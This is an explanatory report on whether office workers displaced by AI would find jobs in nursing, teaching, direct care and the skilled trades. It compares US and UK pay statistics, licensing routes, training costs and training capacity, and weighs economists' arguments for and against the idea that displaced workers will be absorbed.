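# Whether knowledge workers displaced by AI would move into care, the trades and teaching

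## The claim that displaced office workers will be absorbed, and the terms needed to test it

Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, rather than by quitting or being dismissed for cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) may displace knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, such as payroll clerks, software developers and lawyers. A common forecast is that displaced workers will find jobs in care, the skilled trades and teaching, where employers complain of unfilled vacancies. Reabsorption means finding a job in another occupation, whatever the pay, so a lawyer who becomes a care assistant counts as reabsorbed.

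As of late 2026, no economy-wide displacement has occurred in the United States. Even Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and work who fears much displacement, describes the labour market as still mostly intact. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that hiring has weakened in jobs whose tasks AI can do, most clearly among workers aged 22 to 25.

### Clerical and professional workers

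Office workers differ greatly in how much they have to lose. Economists told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that public debate focuses on software engineers, lawyers and consultants and neglects back-office staff, who could be the most vulnerable. In the McKinsey study *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport.

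Kinder describes a woman of nearly fifty who earned about $200,000 as a senior official at USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, until the government dismantled it. The most realistic alternative she found was a Virginia programme that trains graduates as teachers. She could enter quickly, but the salary of around $80,000 would be a 60 percent pay cut. The same job would nearly double the pay of a records clerk earning $42,000. But the programme requires a bachelor's degree, and clerical work is not usually a graduate job, as Kinder noted in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, so the clerk may have to earn a degree first.

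Care work is similarly divided. Home health aides, nursing assistants and other direct care workers need little formal training and earn little. Registered nurses earn far more but need a degree or diploma and a licence. The labour economist David Autor told WBUR (2024) that when computers reduced the number of clerical and factory jobs in past decades, many people who could not move up into the professions went into cleaning, security, food service and low-paid home health care.

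### The argument for absorption

In the strongest version of the argument, AI takes over work done at a screen but leaves work that must be done by hand or in person. As office services get cheaper, households spend a good part of the savings on health, schooling and housing. Hospitals, schools and builders are already short of staff, and many of their workers will soon retire. People who have lost office jobs need an income and can learn, so they fill these vacancies.

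Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford and a prominent advocate for the trades, predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (quoted in Lake, 2026, *‘Plumbers regularly earn more than lawyers’*). That June he had put the country's shortage at 600,000 factory workers and 500,000 construction workers, with another 400,000 car technicians needed within three years, according to Fortune. He blames a lack of awareness of the problem. He has also said that the country spends too little on vocational training, that the training suits 1950 better than 2050, and that this has contributed to a decline in blue-collar productivity (Fortune, 2025). The AI boom adds to demand for the trades because tradespeople build and service the data centres.

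By September 2026 Farley was making the claim more carefully. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’*, he says that spreadsheet work in finance, call-centre work and entry-level programming will be "changed and eliminated", while most trade jobs will be "both using AI and also protected from it". He argues that AI will not soon be able to replace electricians and mechanics in diagnosing faults and working safely around complex physical systems. In November trades leaders conceded in Fore (2026), *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, that no job is permanently safe, but they stood by their estimate that employers must fill 1.7 million skilled-trade jobs a year.

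That estimate comes from a coalition that Ford launched with BlackRock, Google and the workwear maker Carhartt. *Ford CEO Jim Farley teams with Jamie Dimon on $2 billion initiative* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the coalition's report. Some 18 million Americans work in the trades, so 1.7 million openings a year is more than nine percent of the workforce. The trades are not growing nearly that fast, so most of the openings must come from people retiring or leaving. Those jobs still need to be filled, but if some people left because of the pay or the strain, newcomers will face the same conditions.

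Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes the case for care and teaching in *What will be scarce?* (2026). When machines make something cheaply, its price falls and buyers have more real income, which they mostly spend on other things. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. As people spent a smaller share of their income on food, work moved to factories and then to services. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts and relative price changes for only about a quarter. He expects AI to push spending into what he calls the relational sector, where customers value the human presence itself. This sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and much of hospitality. He estimates that such sectors already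 employ nearly 50 million Americans.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, replied that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep giving them other things to buy. That seems to apply better to singers than to nurses, since Autor estimates in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* that health care takes roughly one in five American dollars. The real limit of Imas's argument is that he explains which sectors grow, not whether an accountant who loses her job becomes one of the extra nurses. OpenAI's policy paper *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes expanding jobs in care, education and community services, but deliberately creating jobs is different from already having vacancies to fill.

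Farley is also mostly talking about young people choosing careers, since his question in 2025 was whether tech companies are "where we want all of our kids to go". Axios' *Blue-collar revenge*, a 2025 article built on a Microsoft ranking of jobs by their vulnerability to AI, explicitly extends the idea to displaced adults. The 40 most vulnerable occupations employ about 11 million people and the 40 least vulnerable about 5.5 million, and the article says "all those extra folks have to go somewhere". If all 11 million moved into the second group, it would triple in size. Nobody expects quite that, since the two lists leave out most occupations and a vulnerable job may survive, but the figures hardly support the claim that displaced workers will be absorbed.

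### Kinder's objection

Kinder calls the advice to learn a trade "one of the laziest moves in the discourse". She argues that plumbers earn good money partly because apprenticeships, licences and years of practice keep them scarce. If displaced lawyers and consultants headed for the trades along with all the 18-year-olds who no longer trust college, either the shortage of trainers would delay most of them, or training would expand and the extra workers would drive wages down.

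Who loses depends on whether licensing keeps most displaced office workers out of the trades. The few who qualify under strict licensing would still earn good pay, and Kinder grants that the trades are a fine option for some individuals. If many people get in, wages would fall for existing tradespeople too, by an amount that depends on how many arrive and how fast demand grows. Kinder estimates neither. She also argues that if AI erodes the value of office skills generally, other office jobs with similar pay will shrink just as displaced workers start looking for them, which would send more people towards the trades than any single round of layoffs would suggest.

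Jennifer Schwab Wangers objects to the idea in Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, even though she runs marketing and sales at a company that sells vocational training products. She writes that a new heating and air-conditioning technician earns $20 to $25 an hour in many areas, or about $42,000 to $52,000 for a full-time year, which is a steep fall for someone who spent 15 years building a six-figure career. Starting pay overstates the lasting loss, however. An industry institute told Axios that an early class from its programme for maintenance technicians averaged $95,000 within five years of graduating. Higher pay may be worth that wait for a 30-year-old, but probably not for someone who is 58.

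### Exposure, jobs and people

Much of the evidence about who is at risk uses a measure called AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers go through a list of the occupation's tasks, judge whether a system such as ChatGPT would save a good deal of time on each, and add up the results. Exposure rankings do not always agree. According to a Brookings review, several clerical occupations rank low on how much their workers use AI now but high on how much of their work it could do, so whether a clerk appears to be at risk depends on the ranking used.

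Exposure to AI also does not necessarily lead to job loss. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish the expert tasks in a job from the simple ones. Accounting software automated the simple tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialised, so wages rose and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems automated the harder tasks of warehouse clerks, whose employment grew while their wages fell. Exposed workers may therefore lose their jobs or keep them at lower pay, depending on which tasks are automated.

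It also matters whether people are incumbents, who already work in an occupation when it shrinks, or entrants, who are choosing their first. Yoder describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who watched ChatGPT do the tasks of his summer internship and signed up to teach instead. He now teaches third grade in New York. His story is good evidence that AI can steer people into teaching, but he was an entrant who had never lost a marketing job or relied on a marketing salary to pay a mortgage. Autor told Issues in Science and Technology that occupational change is usually generational: a translator's children may choose data science, which "doesn't directly help the people who are displaced".

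Job totals and averages can hide what happens to displaced workers. If AI destroys a million jobs and creates a million, Autor says, the people who take the new ones are not usually the people who lost the old ones. An average gain of 5 percent could mean that some people end up 90 percent worse off and others 95 percent better off. Kinder calculates that the United States lost roughly 8 million manufacturing jobs over three decades and added more than five times as many in other sectors, but that growth did little for a laid-off car worker whose next job was in a warehouse.

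A rising share of employment can also mislead. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes a model in which blue-collar work makes up a larger fraction of the remaining jobs without necessarily growing in number. If a town with 60 office jobs and 40 manual jobs loses 20 of the office jobs, the manual share rises from 40 percent to 50 percent, even though the town still has only 40 manual jobs.

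### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will leave people without work by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Imas, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates it with David Ricardo, the English economist who first welcomed the machinery of the Industrial Revolution and later feared that it would leave everyone unemployed. Ricardo was right about which jobs would go, but he did not foresee that cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on other things, and that this spending would create new jobs. Imas says that after two centuries of automation, the share of prime-age Americans in work is higher than at any time except around 2000.

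Anyone who expects office automation to leave millions permanently idle has to explain why that pattern should break. But the fallacy is about the quantity of work, and someone can avoid it and still expect displaced workers to end up poorer. In Autor's account of wages, employers pay for expertise, such as knowing how to translate a contract or replace a water heater. When a machine can supply that expertise, the person who spent years acquiring it can still find work, but probably in a job that most adults could learn quickly. Such jobs pay badly however useful they are. Imas himself mentions the telephone operators of 1920 to 1940, who found other work at lower pay.

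Optimists can also mistakenly assume that the amount of work is fixed. A shortage of 500,000 construction workers depends on today's wages and today's level of building, so the number of vacancies could change. Axios notes that demand for tradespeople may fall once the data-centre boom slows. Households that have just lost a professional salary also put off renovations.

### Five questions

The absorption claim combines several claims, and a displaced worker can get stuck at any one of them.

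1. Are there enough openings? National totals are a poor guide. In the report by Farley's coalition, industrial machinery mechanics rank at the 98th percentile of 523 occupations for shortage pressure, electricians at the 85th, and car technicians at only the 54th. New York loses about 9,000 more trades workers a year to other states than it gains.

2. Does the move pay? The right comparison is with the fallback job, the best one the worker could get without retraining. Kinder met a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his early sixties who had earned about $200,000 and now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. A trade job at $50,000 would be a 75 percent cut from his old salary and a clear raise on his present income, before counting the cost of training and the few years he has left to recover it.

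3. Can people qualify? Many of these jobs require a credential, meaning a licence, certificate or degree, and training capacity limits how many people can earn one each year. The coalition estimates that formal programmes prepare about 55 workers for every 100 the trades need, leaving out some on-the-job routes. Advocates can cite that as proof of room for newcomers, but it is equally a sign that newcomers will struggle to find a training place. Autor and Thompson think AI tools could lower the barriers to health care and the trades. That could lower the pay as well: Kinder has heard from doctors of an untrained person performing an ultrasound under AI guidance, a job that pays $85,000 and normally takes a year of study after high school.

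4. Will they choose to? The former USAID official told Kinder she had thought about plumbing, without any real intention of doing it. The engineer said his body could no longer take physical work. Pride matters too, and Autor observes that someone used to $25 an hour may feel that a $15 job is beneath them. Some people will do neither job and leave the labour force, through early retirement or disability benefit.

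5. How fast must it happen? Automating the telephone exchanges took about 20 years, even though the technology already existed. At that pace retirements and the choices of entrants can do much of the adjusting, and few incumbents need to retrain in mid-career. If office jobs disappear within five years, colleges and employers would have to train the incumbents themselves, many at once, alongside the young people who want the same places.

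## Pay statistics on what a knowledge worker would gain or lose by moving

Whether a worker would earn more by moving depends mostly on which office job they lost. The newest official US wage figures are in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which surveys employers about some 830 occupations. The figures are for May 2025, when the median American employee earned $50,980 a year.

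Some office jobs pay well above that and others well below it. The median software developer earned $135,980, according to BLS. *National Wages 13-2011.00*, a page in the government careers database O*NET OnLine, gives $83,680 for accountants. Clerical jobs pay much less, with BLS medians of $48,310 for secretaries and administrative assistants and $44,770 for customer service representatives.

The table shows how much each of these four workers would gain or lose by moving from the median wage in the old job to the median wage in a new one. The wages for health care and the trades are from the BLS, and those for teaching are from its profile *High School Teachers*.

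| New job | Median pay | Software developer | Accountant | Administrative assistant | Customer service representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | $97,550 | −28% | +17% | +102% | +118% |
| High school teacher | $72,040 | −47% | −14% | +49% | +61% |
| Kindergarten or elementary teacher | $63,820 | −53% | −24% | +32% | +43% |
| Plumber, pipefitter or steamfitter | $63,800 | −53% | −24% | +32% | +43% |
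| Electrician | $63,190 | −54% | −24% | +31% | +41% |
| Nursing assistant or orderly | $41,870 | −69% | −50% | −13% | −6% |
| Home health or personal care aide | $35,800 | −74% | −57% | −26% | −20% |

The developer takes a pay cut in every row, and the accountant in every row but nursing. The two clerical workers would gain by becoming nurses, teachers, electricians or plumbers, and would lose by going into direct care. (Receptionists, with a median of only $38,010, would gain about 10 percent as nursing assistants.)

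The low-paying direct care jobs are the easiest to enter. An administrative assistant could probably start as a home health aide within weeks, but she would earn a quarter less than before. Most of the jobs that would raise her pay by 30 percent or more require a licence, which means completing a degree or a long apprenticeship first. Some building work is an exception. Drywall installers need no formal credential and have a median pay of $59,780, though it is unclear how many fifty-year-old office workers could hang drywall all day.

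Forecasts of growing employment in "care" can obscure this difference. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs compared with 3.4 million for registered nurses.

What a displaced worker gains or loses by retraining depends on the job she would otherwise take. Suppose a developer can find no development work and her best alternative is a help desk job. The BLS median for computer user support specialists is $29.74 an hour, or about $61,900 for a full-time year. Nursing would pay 58 percent more, but working as an electrician would pay only 2 percent more, which is hardly worth years of apprenticeship. If AI takes over help desks too and she has to fall back on customer service, the electrician's wage is 41 percent higher. The case for retraining therefore gets stronger as AI removes more of the office jobs she could fall back on,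 even though electricians earn no more than before.

### What a newcomer earns

Few people start a new occupation at its median wage. Teachers start at $48,112 on average, according to *Educator Pay in America* (2026), from the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union. That is almost exactly what the median administrative assistant earns. In the trades, helpers' pay gives a rough idea of starting pay. It averages $44,080 for electricians' helpers and $43,730 for plumbers' helpers, according to BLS's *Highest and lowest paying construction and extraction occupations, May 2025*. A clerical worker would therefore start at about the same pay or slightly less, and the 30 or 40 percent raise in the table would come later, if she stays. The accountant who goes into teaching would start on over 40 percent less than before.

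However, many displaced workers were not earning the median in their old jobs. Hiring has weakened most for young workers, who tend to be near the bottom of the pay range. According to WageDex, which republishes BLS data, the lowest-paid tenth of developers earn less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth earn more than $214,670. Moving to the median electrician's pay would mean a pay cut of 23 percent for someone at the lower figure and 71 percent for someone at the higher one.

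Experienced tradespeople can earn well above the median. A quarter of electricians earn at least $83,940, slightly more than the median accountant, and a tenth earn more than $108,510, according to Hyring's *Electrician salary in USA*, which repeats the BLS percentiles. That tenth is about 75,000 of the roughly 757,000 electricians on payrolls, so journalists' examples of young electricians earning six figures are credible but not typical. NAHB (2026), the home builders' trade association, reports a median of $80,000 for supervisors of construction trades and $74,460 for building inspectors. Inspection might suit an older recruit used to office work, since it involves checking work against codes and contracts. However, most of these better-paid workers have years of site experience.

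### Overtime, owners and region

The BLS wage figures leave out overtime, extra pay for night shifts, most bonuses and all benefits. BLS notes that overtime is common among electricians. The median electrician earns about $30.38 an hour, so working 45-hour weeks for 50 weeks, with time and a half for the extra five hours, would add about $11,400 and bring the total close to $74,600. That would make up more than half of the accountant's loss. Nurses who work nights also earn more than the table shows. But so do software developers who get annual bonuses and company shares, which at the big technology companies can be worth more than any electrician's overtime. Including all of this pay would probably not strengthen the case for moving into the trades.

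BLS also excludes the self-employed. This matters more for plumbers and electricians than for nurses or teachers, because many people in the trades hope to run their own business. A successful owner can earn far more than an employee, but part of that income compensates for buying a van and tools and for the risk of a bad year, and a newcomer must qualify in the trade before earning any of it. At the low end of the pay scale, the survey omits aides whom families employ directly in their own homes.

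Region can change the size of a pay loss and sometimes turn it into a gain. The median nurse in California earns $140,270, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RN median pay by state*, which is more than the median software developer earns nationally. But the median developer in California earns $174,410, so a developer there who became a nurse would take a pay cut of about 20 percent instead of 28 percent. In Alabama and South Dakota, nurses average about $77,000. Average pay for elementary teachers ranges from $52,300 in Mississippi to $97,970 in Washington state. Electricians average $99,750 in Oregon, the highest of any state in EC&M's *The top 5 highest paying cities for electricians 2025*, compared with about $71,500 nationally.

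None of these figures accounts for housing costs, which offset much of the Californian nurse's advantage. Someone with a mortgage and a working spouse also can't easily move to Oregon for the wage, so the local figures are the relevant ones.

### Do plumbers earn more than lawyers?

The phrase "plumbers regularly earn more than lawyers" comes from a podcast interview with the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley. According to Lake, he was describing a future he envisions, not present pay.

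At present the claim is false. The median lawyer earns $159,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which is two and a half times the median plumber's $63,800. There is some overlap, since a quarter of lawyers earn less than $102,990 and a tenth earn less than $78,360, according to Hyring's *Attorney salary in USA*. An older BLS table, from *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for May 2023, puts the best-paid tenth of plumbers above $103,140. So a plumber at the 90th percentile earns about as much as a lawyer at the 25th.

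The survey leaves out plumbers who own their firms, but it also leaves out partners in unincorporated law firms, who are among the best-paid lawyers, so counting both groups seems unlikely to close the $96,000 gap. A fairer defence of the claim is that lawyers spend seven years at university and often borrow heavily to do it, which narrows the difference over a lifetime.

Priestley may yet prove right, but pay would have to change a lot. If AI halved the median lawyer's pay to about $80,000, plumbers' pay would still have to rise by a quarter to match it. Plumbers already earn slightly more than paralegals, whose median pay is $62,890, so a laid-off paralegal could reasonably see plumbing as offering similar pay and better prospects. A laid-off lawyer who became a plumber would take a 60 percent pay cut, but would earn about as much as in paralegal work if that were the alternative.

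### The teacher pay penalty

Teachers' pay looks different depending on the comparison. American public school teachers earned 25.2 percent less than comparable graduates in 2025, according to *The teacher pay penalty remained high in 2025* from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. The gap was 6.1 percent in 1996 and reached a record 26.9 percent in 2024.

The estimate comes from a federal household survey. The institute compares full-time workers aged 18 to 64 who have at least a bachelor's degree, using weekly pay so that teachers' long summers do not distort the result. Public school teachers averaged $1,472 a week in 2025 and other graduates $2,396, a raw gap of 39 percent. But the groups differ in age, sex, education and where they live, all of which affect pay. The institute therefore uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the gap between teachers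 and other graduates who are alike in these respects. The percentage gap is (e^*b* − 1) × 100, where *b* is the regression coefficient for being a public school teacher. A coefficient of about −0.29 gives the 25.2 percent gap.

The pay gap between teachers and other graduates is 20.0 percent among women and 34.5 percent among men. By state, it ranges from 10.4 percent in Rhode Island to 40.7 percent in Colorado. In 1960, women who taught earned 14.7 percent more than other women with degrees, mainly because so few other professions would hire them. As those professions opened up, schools could no longer rely on educated women having few other options.

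Benefits narrow the pay gap between public school teachers and comparable professionals from 25.2 percent to 14.5 percent. For each dollar of wages, teachers receive about 44 cents in benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions, while other professionals receive about 26 cents. A teacher earns $74.80 in wages for every $100 a comparable professional earns. With benefits, the teacher receives about $108 and the other professional about $126.

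Critics of such estimates say that this still undervalues the pension. The institute counts what the employer pays in, but a guaranteed pension can be worth more to the teacher than the contributions, because the government carries the risk that investments do badly. But in many states part of the contribution goes towards old pension debts, which is worth nothing to a new recruit. Pensions are also usually worth more after long service, and in some states a teacher needs ten years to qualify at all. A displaced accountant who starts teaching at 55 would get the health insurance but perhaps not much of a pension. Her real penalty is probably between 14.5 and 25.2 percent.

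The other common objection is that teachers work a shorter year, and BLS notes that many have a ten-month one. The median high school teacher's salary divided by ten is $7,204 a month, while the accountant's salary divided by twelve is $6,973. So the teacher earns slightly more for each month worked, before allowing for the accountant's own holidays. The institute compares weekly pay to account for this, and the 25 percent gap remains. Free summers have real value, especially to parents, but a displaced worker would still have to cover twelve months of expenses with the salary.

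The penalty compares teachers, on average, with all other graduates, most of whom have not lost a job. If AI pushed down pay in other graduate professions, the penalty would shrink even if teachers' pay did not rise. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in 2025, when the penalty shrank while teachers' average weekly pay fell slightly after inflation and other graduates' pay fell a little more.

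The table's 2025 median for high school teachers should be treated with caution, because it implies a rise of nearly 12 percent from the May 2024 median of $64,580 reported by BLS. Teachers did not get a raise that large. Turner (2026) reports in *Inflation is sucking the life out of teacher pay raises, report says* that the average salary of public school teachers rose 3.5 percent to $74,495 and, after inflation, was still below its 2017 level. With the 2024 median, the accountant who became a high school teacher would lose 23 percent instead of 14.

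Teachers earn less than other graduates in most rich countries, though the gap is usually smaller than in the United States.

### Why shortages do not simply raise pay

Schools have trouble raising pay to fill vacancies because most teachers work for local government. A district typically pays according to a published scale, based on years of service and qualifications, and the money comes from taxes. A school that is short of physics teachers often can't pay them more without paying everyone more. When inflation jumped in 2022, teachers' average weekly pay fell about 9 percent in real terms and has not recovered, while other graduates' pay hardly changed. The Economic Policy Institute attributes the difference to private employers being able to respond to economic conditions when school districts could not.

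A wave of white-collar layoffs could also lead to teacher layoffs. It would reduce the income tax that many states rely on, and BLS warns that school boards may lay off teachers when state and local governments run deficits. Unions may raise teachers' pay. NEA reports that teachers earn 24 percent more in states where they have bargaining rights, though some of that difference surely reflects the higher cost of living in many of those states.

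Home care depends on public money too. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, pays for much of it, and states set or approve the rates. An agency that receives a fixed sum for an hour of care cannot raise wages much without running at a loss, even if it has many vacancies. Legislators would have to fund higher rates, which would be expensive because there are so many aides. If all 4.3 million worked full time, a raise of one dollar an hour would cost about $9 billion a year, and raising their median pay to that of an administrative assistant would cost roughly $54 billion. The actual cost would be lower because many aides work part time.

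Britain has a similar arrangement. Local councils buy much of England's social care, and the rates they pay limit the wages care companies can offer. Care workers therefore earn close to the legal minimum, which was £12.21 an hour in 2025–26, or about £23,800 a year for a 37.5-hour week. A newly qualified nurse in the National Health Service started on £31,049, on a national scale that a hospital cannot easily depart from even if it has many vacancies. Full-time electricians, whose employers are mostly private, typically earned somewhat under £40,000.

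Employers may also hold wages down because workers have few other places to go, which economists call monopsony power. Suppose the only hospital in a town employs ten nurses at $45 an hour, and an eleventh would come for $47. If the hospital has to pay all its nurses the same, hiring her costs $47 plus a $2 raise for each of the other ten, for a total of $67 an hour. The hospital may well leave the post empty and continue to report a shortage rather than pay what it takes to fill it.

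Nurses' median pay was $93,600 in May 2024, according to BLS, and it grew 4.2 percent over the following year.

Median pay for electricians and plumbers rose more slowly than consumer prices between May 2023 and May 2025, despite a building boom and a much-discussed shortage of workers. The median electrician's wage rose from $61,590 to $63,190, or 2.6 percent, and the median plumber's rose 3.7 percent, while prices rose by more than 5 percent. One would have expected even larger raises in the trades, because most electricians work for private contractors, and a technology company in a hurry to open a data centre can afford to pay more for the wiring.

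These figures could understate a recent rise in electricians' pay. BLS pools three years of surveys for each estimate, so a sudden rise takes time to appear, and the newest figures end in May 2025. Contractors on urgent projects may also be paying more through overtime, which the survey leaves out. Data centres employ only some of the country's electricians, so wages could rise sharply on those sites without moving the national median much.

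Pay rose faster at the bottom of the trade. The 10th-percentile wage for electricians went up by nearly 11 percent over the two years, from $38,470 to $42,640, while the number of electricians on payrolls grew by about 6 percent. Contractors seem to have hired more people and paid the newest of them better. A customer service representative could now start as an electrician for only slightly less than her old wage, but an accountant would still start at about half of his.

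## Entry rules and training places in nursing, teaching and the trades

A clerical worker who wants the higher pay of a nurse, teacher or electrician needs an income until she has her licence. An accelerated nursing course can take as little as a year but is unpaid. An electrical apprenticeship takes four or five years but is a paid job from the first day. Some teachers start on a full salary within months and finish their training in the evenings.

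Direct care is the easiest to enter. Under federal rules, nursing assistants in nursing homes that accept Medicare or Medicaid must complete at least 75 hours of training, including 16 hours of supervised practice, and pass a test. Home health aides at Medicare-certified agencies also need 75 hours. Some states require twice that. There is no federal minimum for personal care aides. A nursing home may put a trainee to work before she finishes and cannot charge her for the course, so a laid-off receptionist could be earning an aide's full pay within a month or two. But the 75 hours generally do not count towards a nursing degree.

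### Nursing

Everyone who becomes a registered nurse in the United States must complete an approved programme and then pass the same licensing exam, the NCLEX-RN. The traditional programme is a four-year bachelor's degree, in which someone who already has a degree would repeat a good deal of general education. For a clerk who never went to university, the best option is probably a two-year associate degree at a community college. Its fees are much lower, but prerequisites often stretch it to three years, and many hospitals prefer nurses with a bachelor's.

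An accountant would more likely take an accelerated bachelor's degree, which is meant for graduates in other subjects. *Accelerated Nursing Programs*, a guide from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing, gives its length as 11 to 18 months, including prerequisites. NurseJournal's *Second Degree Nursing Programs*, a commercial guide, gives 12 to 24 months without them. The prerequisites usually include anatomy, physiology, microbiology and chemistry, which few accountants took at college. The program in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nursing, BSN (Accelerated Program) Four-Year Plan* has 49 credits and takes 12 months, while Oakland University's *Nursing (Accelerated 2nd Degree)* has 69 credits and takes two years. For most office workers, two years from the decision to the first nursing shift seems realistic. Someone who sees a layoff coming could take the science courses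 in the evenings and save several months.

Accelerated students complete as many clinical hours as other nursing students, between 400 and 900 according to NurseJournal. They save time by getting credit for their first degree and studying full time with no breaks between terms. Colleges typically require a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4, and they advertise good results. Sacred Heart University's *Second Degree Accelerated BSN* reports that everyone in its 2025 class passed the licensing exam.

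Tuition runs from $450 to $1,040 a credit, according to NurseJournal, so a 49-credit course would cost between $22,000 and $51,000, and a 69-credit course between $31,000 and $72,000. Schools encourage accelerated students not to work, and the lost wages can easily add as much again. A median customer service job would have paid about $45,000 over the same year. AACN acknowledges that financial aid is limited. Federal Pell grants generally go to students who do not yet have a bachelor's degree. Some hospitals repay the tuition of graduates they hire, but this does not cover living expenses during the course.

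In England a nursing degree takes three years, or two for some graduates whose earlier study or experience counts towards it. The regulator has long required about 2,300 hours of practice, several times the American figure. Tuition is around £9,500 a year. Students can borrow this, and most also receive a grant of at least £5,000 a year. New nurses register without taking a national exam after their degree. An English accountant would therefore take longer to qualify as a nurse than an American one, but would need much less cash up front.

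### Teaching

About 77 percent of American teachers in 2019–20 had trained in the traditional way, according to Beach, King and Rotherham (2025) in *The Pandemic Learning Project*. They took a university programme, taught under supervision and passed one or more licensing tests before getting a class of their own. Someone who already has a degree can do this as a postgraduate, usually in one or two years, but must pay tuition and normally works unpaid as a student teacher for a term or more.

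The other 23 percent came through alternative programmes, which suit career changers better. *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?* (Deneault and Riehl, 2026) describes how these work in Texas. A graduate takes a short set of courses, often online, and passes an exam in the subject she will teach. She then receives a one-year probationary licence, which lets her teach full-time at normal pay. During that year she finishes the coursework in her spare time and passes a second exam, on teaching methods. If all goes well, she has a standard certificate by the start of her second year.

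For-profit companies train about half of Texas's new teachers, and their fees are low. The average fee fell from about $6,400 in the early 2000s to about $4,900 by 2024, in 2024 dollars. The companies also collect less of it up front, so a trainee can pay most of the bill from her first salary. For a displaced worker with a mortgage, this is a much better deal than a year of unpaid nursing school, if a school hires her to teach.

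Teach for America, which recruited the marketing student in Yoder's article, works similarly. Recruits train over the summer and commit to teaching for two years in a school that serves poor children. The district pays them a teacher's salary while they work towards certification.

Teacher licensing tests are a modest obstacle for confident graduates but a larger one for others. Tests in the widely used Praxis series cost $64 to $209 per attempt. Between 24 and 55 percent of prospective elementary teachers fail their first test, depending on the state. Beach and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of those who failed never tried again.

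The standard route into teaching for graduates in England is a one-year postgraduate course, mostly spent in schools. It costs about £9,500, which is covered by a loan. In 2025–26 the government paid trainees in mathematics, physics, chemistry and computing tax-free bursaries of up to £29,000, which a displaced software developer could live on. Trainee primary teachers get no bursary, so they would need savings, a working partner or one of the salaried training posts. New teachers then have a two-year induction with support and full pay.

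### The trades

An apprentice learns on the job from qualified tradespeople and attends classes, often in the evening. Hsu (2026) reports in *She went to college to become a social worker* that college graduates are now entering these programmes, including at an electrical training centre in Columbus, Ohio. A degree does not shorten the training much.

Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association, says it is nearly impossible to become an electrician in the United States without an apprenticeship. States require between 4,000 and 8,000 hours of work as an apprentice before granting a licence, which is two to four years of full-time work, and many union programmes last five years. Plumbers train in a similar way for four or five years. In both trades, some states leave licensing to cities and counties. Training is similarly long in Australia, where plumbers who finished an apprenticeship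 took an average of 3 years and 11 months, according to NCVER's *Apprentice and trainee completion rates 2025*.

First-year apprentices commonly earn 40 to 50 percent of the rate for a journeyman, or fully qualified worker, and get a raise every six or twelve months. Where journeymen earn a union rate of $50 an hour, half comes to $52,000 for a full-time year, more than a customer service representative earns. Where they earn $35, half comes to about $36,000, close to the pay of a home health aide. Tuition is usually free or cheap, so the main cost is several years of reduced pay.

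Applicants to union electrical apprenticeships, such as those of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), typically take an aptitude test and then an interview. The test has 33 algebra questions in 46 minutes and 36 reading questions in 51 minutes, according to the commercial guide *How to Get Into an IBEW Apprenticeship*. An accountant should be able to pass it without much trouble, but the wait may be harder. The programme run by IBEW Local 96 and Worcester Electrical JATC in Massachusetts is taking applications from March 2026 to February 2027 for classes in 2027/28. If the next round follows the same calendar, someone laid off in March 2027 would start in 2028 and, in a five-year programme, qualify in 2033.

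### How many people the training can take

American nursing schools turned away 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, including 75,255 for entry-level bachelor's programmes, according to AACN's *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026). The total was up from about 66,000 in 2023 (Becker's Hospital Review, *66,000 qualified nursing applications turned down amid faculty shortages*) and 80,162 in 2024 (Wisconsin Center for Nursing, *Nursing School Enrollment on the Rise*).

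These figures count rejected applications, though people often quote them as counts of would-be nurses. Someone who applies to six schools and gets into one adds five rejections to the total and still becomes a nurse. The number of people shut out must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Even so, schools are already rejecting qualified applicants, so it is hard to see where a large extra group of displaced office workers would fit.

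The main reasons schools give are too few clinical placements, teachers, classrooms and preceptors (working nurses who supervise students), along with budget cuts. Low pay explains part of the teacher shortage. According to AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet*, nursing professors with a master's degree earn an average of $82,762, while the median for advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, is $134,920. The share of nursing teachers aged 65 or over doubled to 34 percent between 2017 and 2024.

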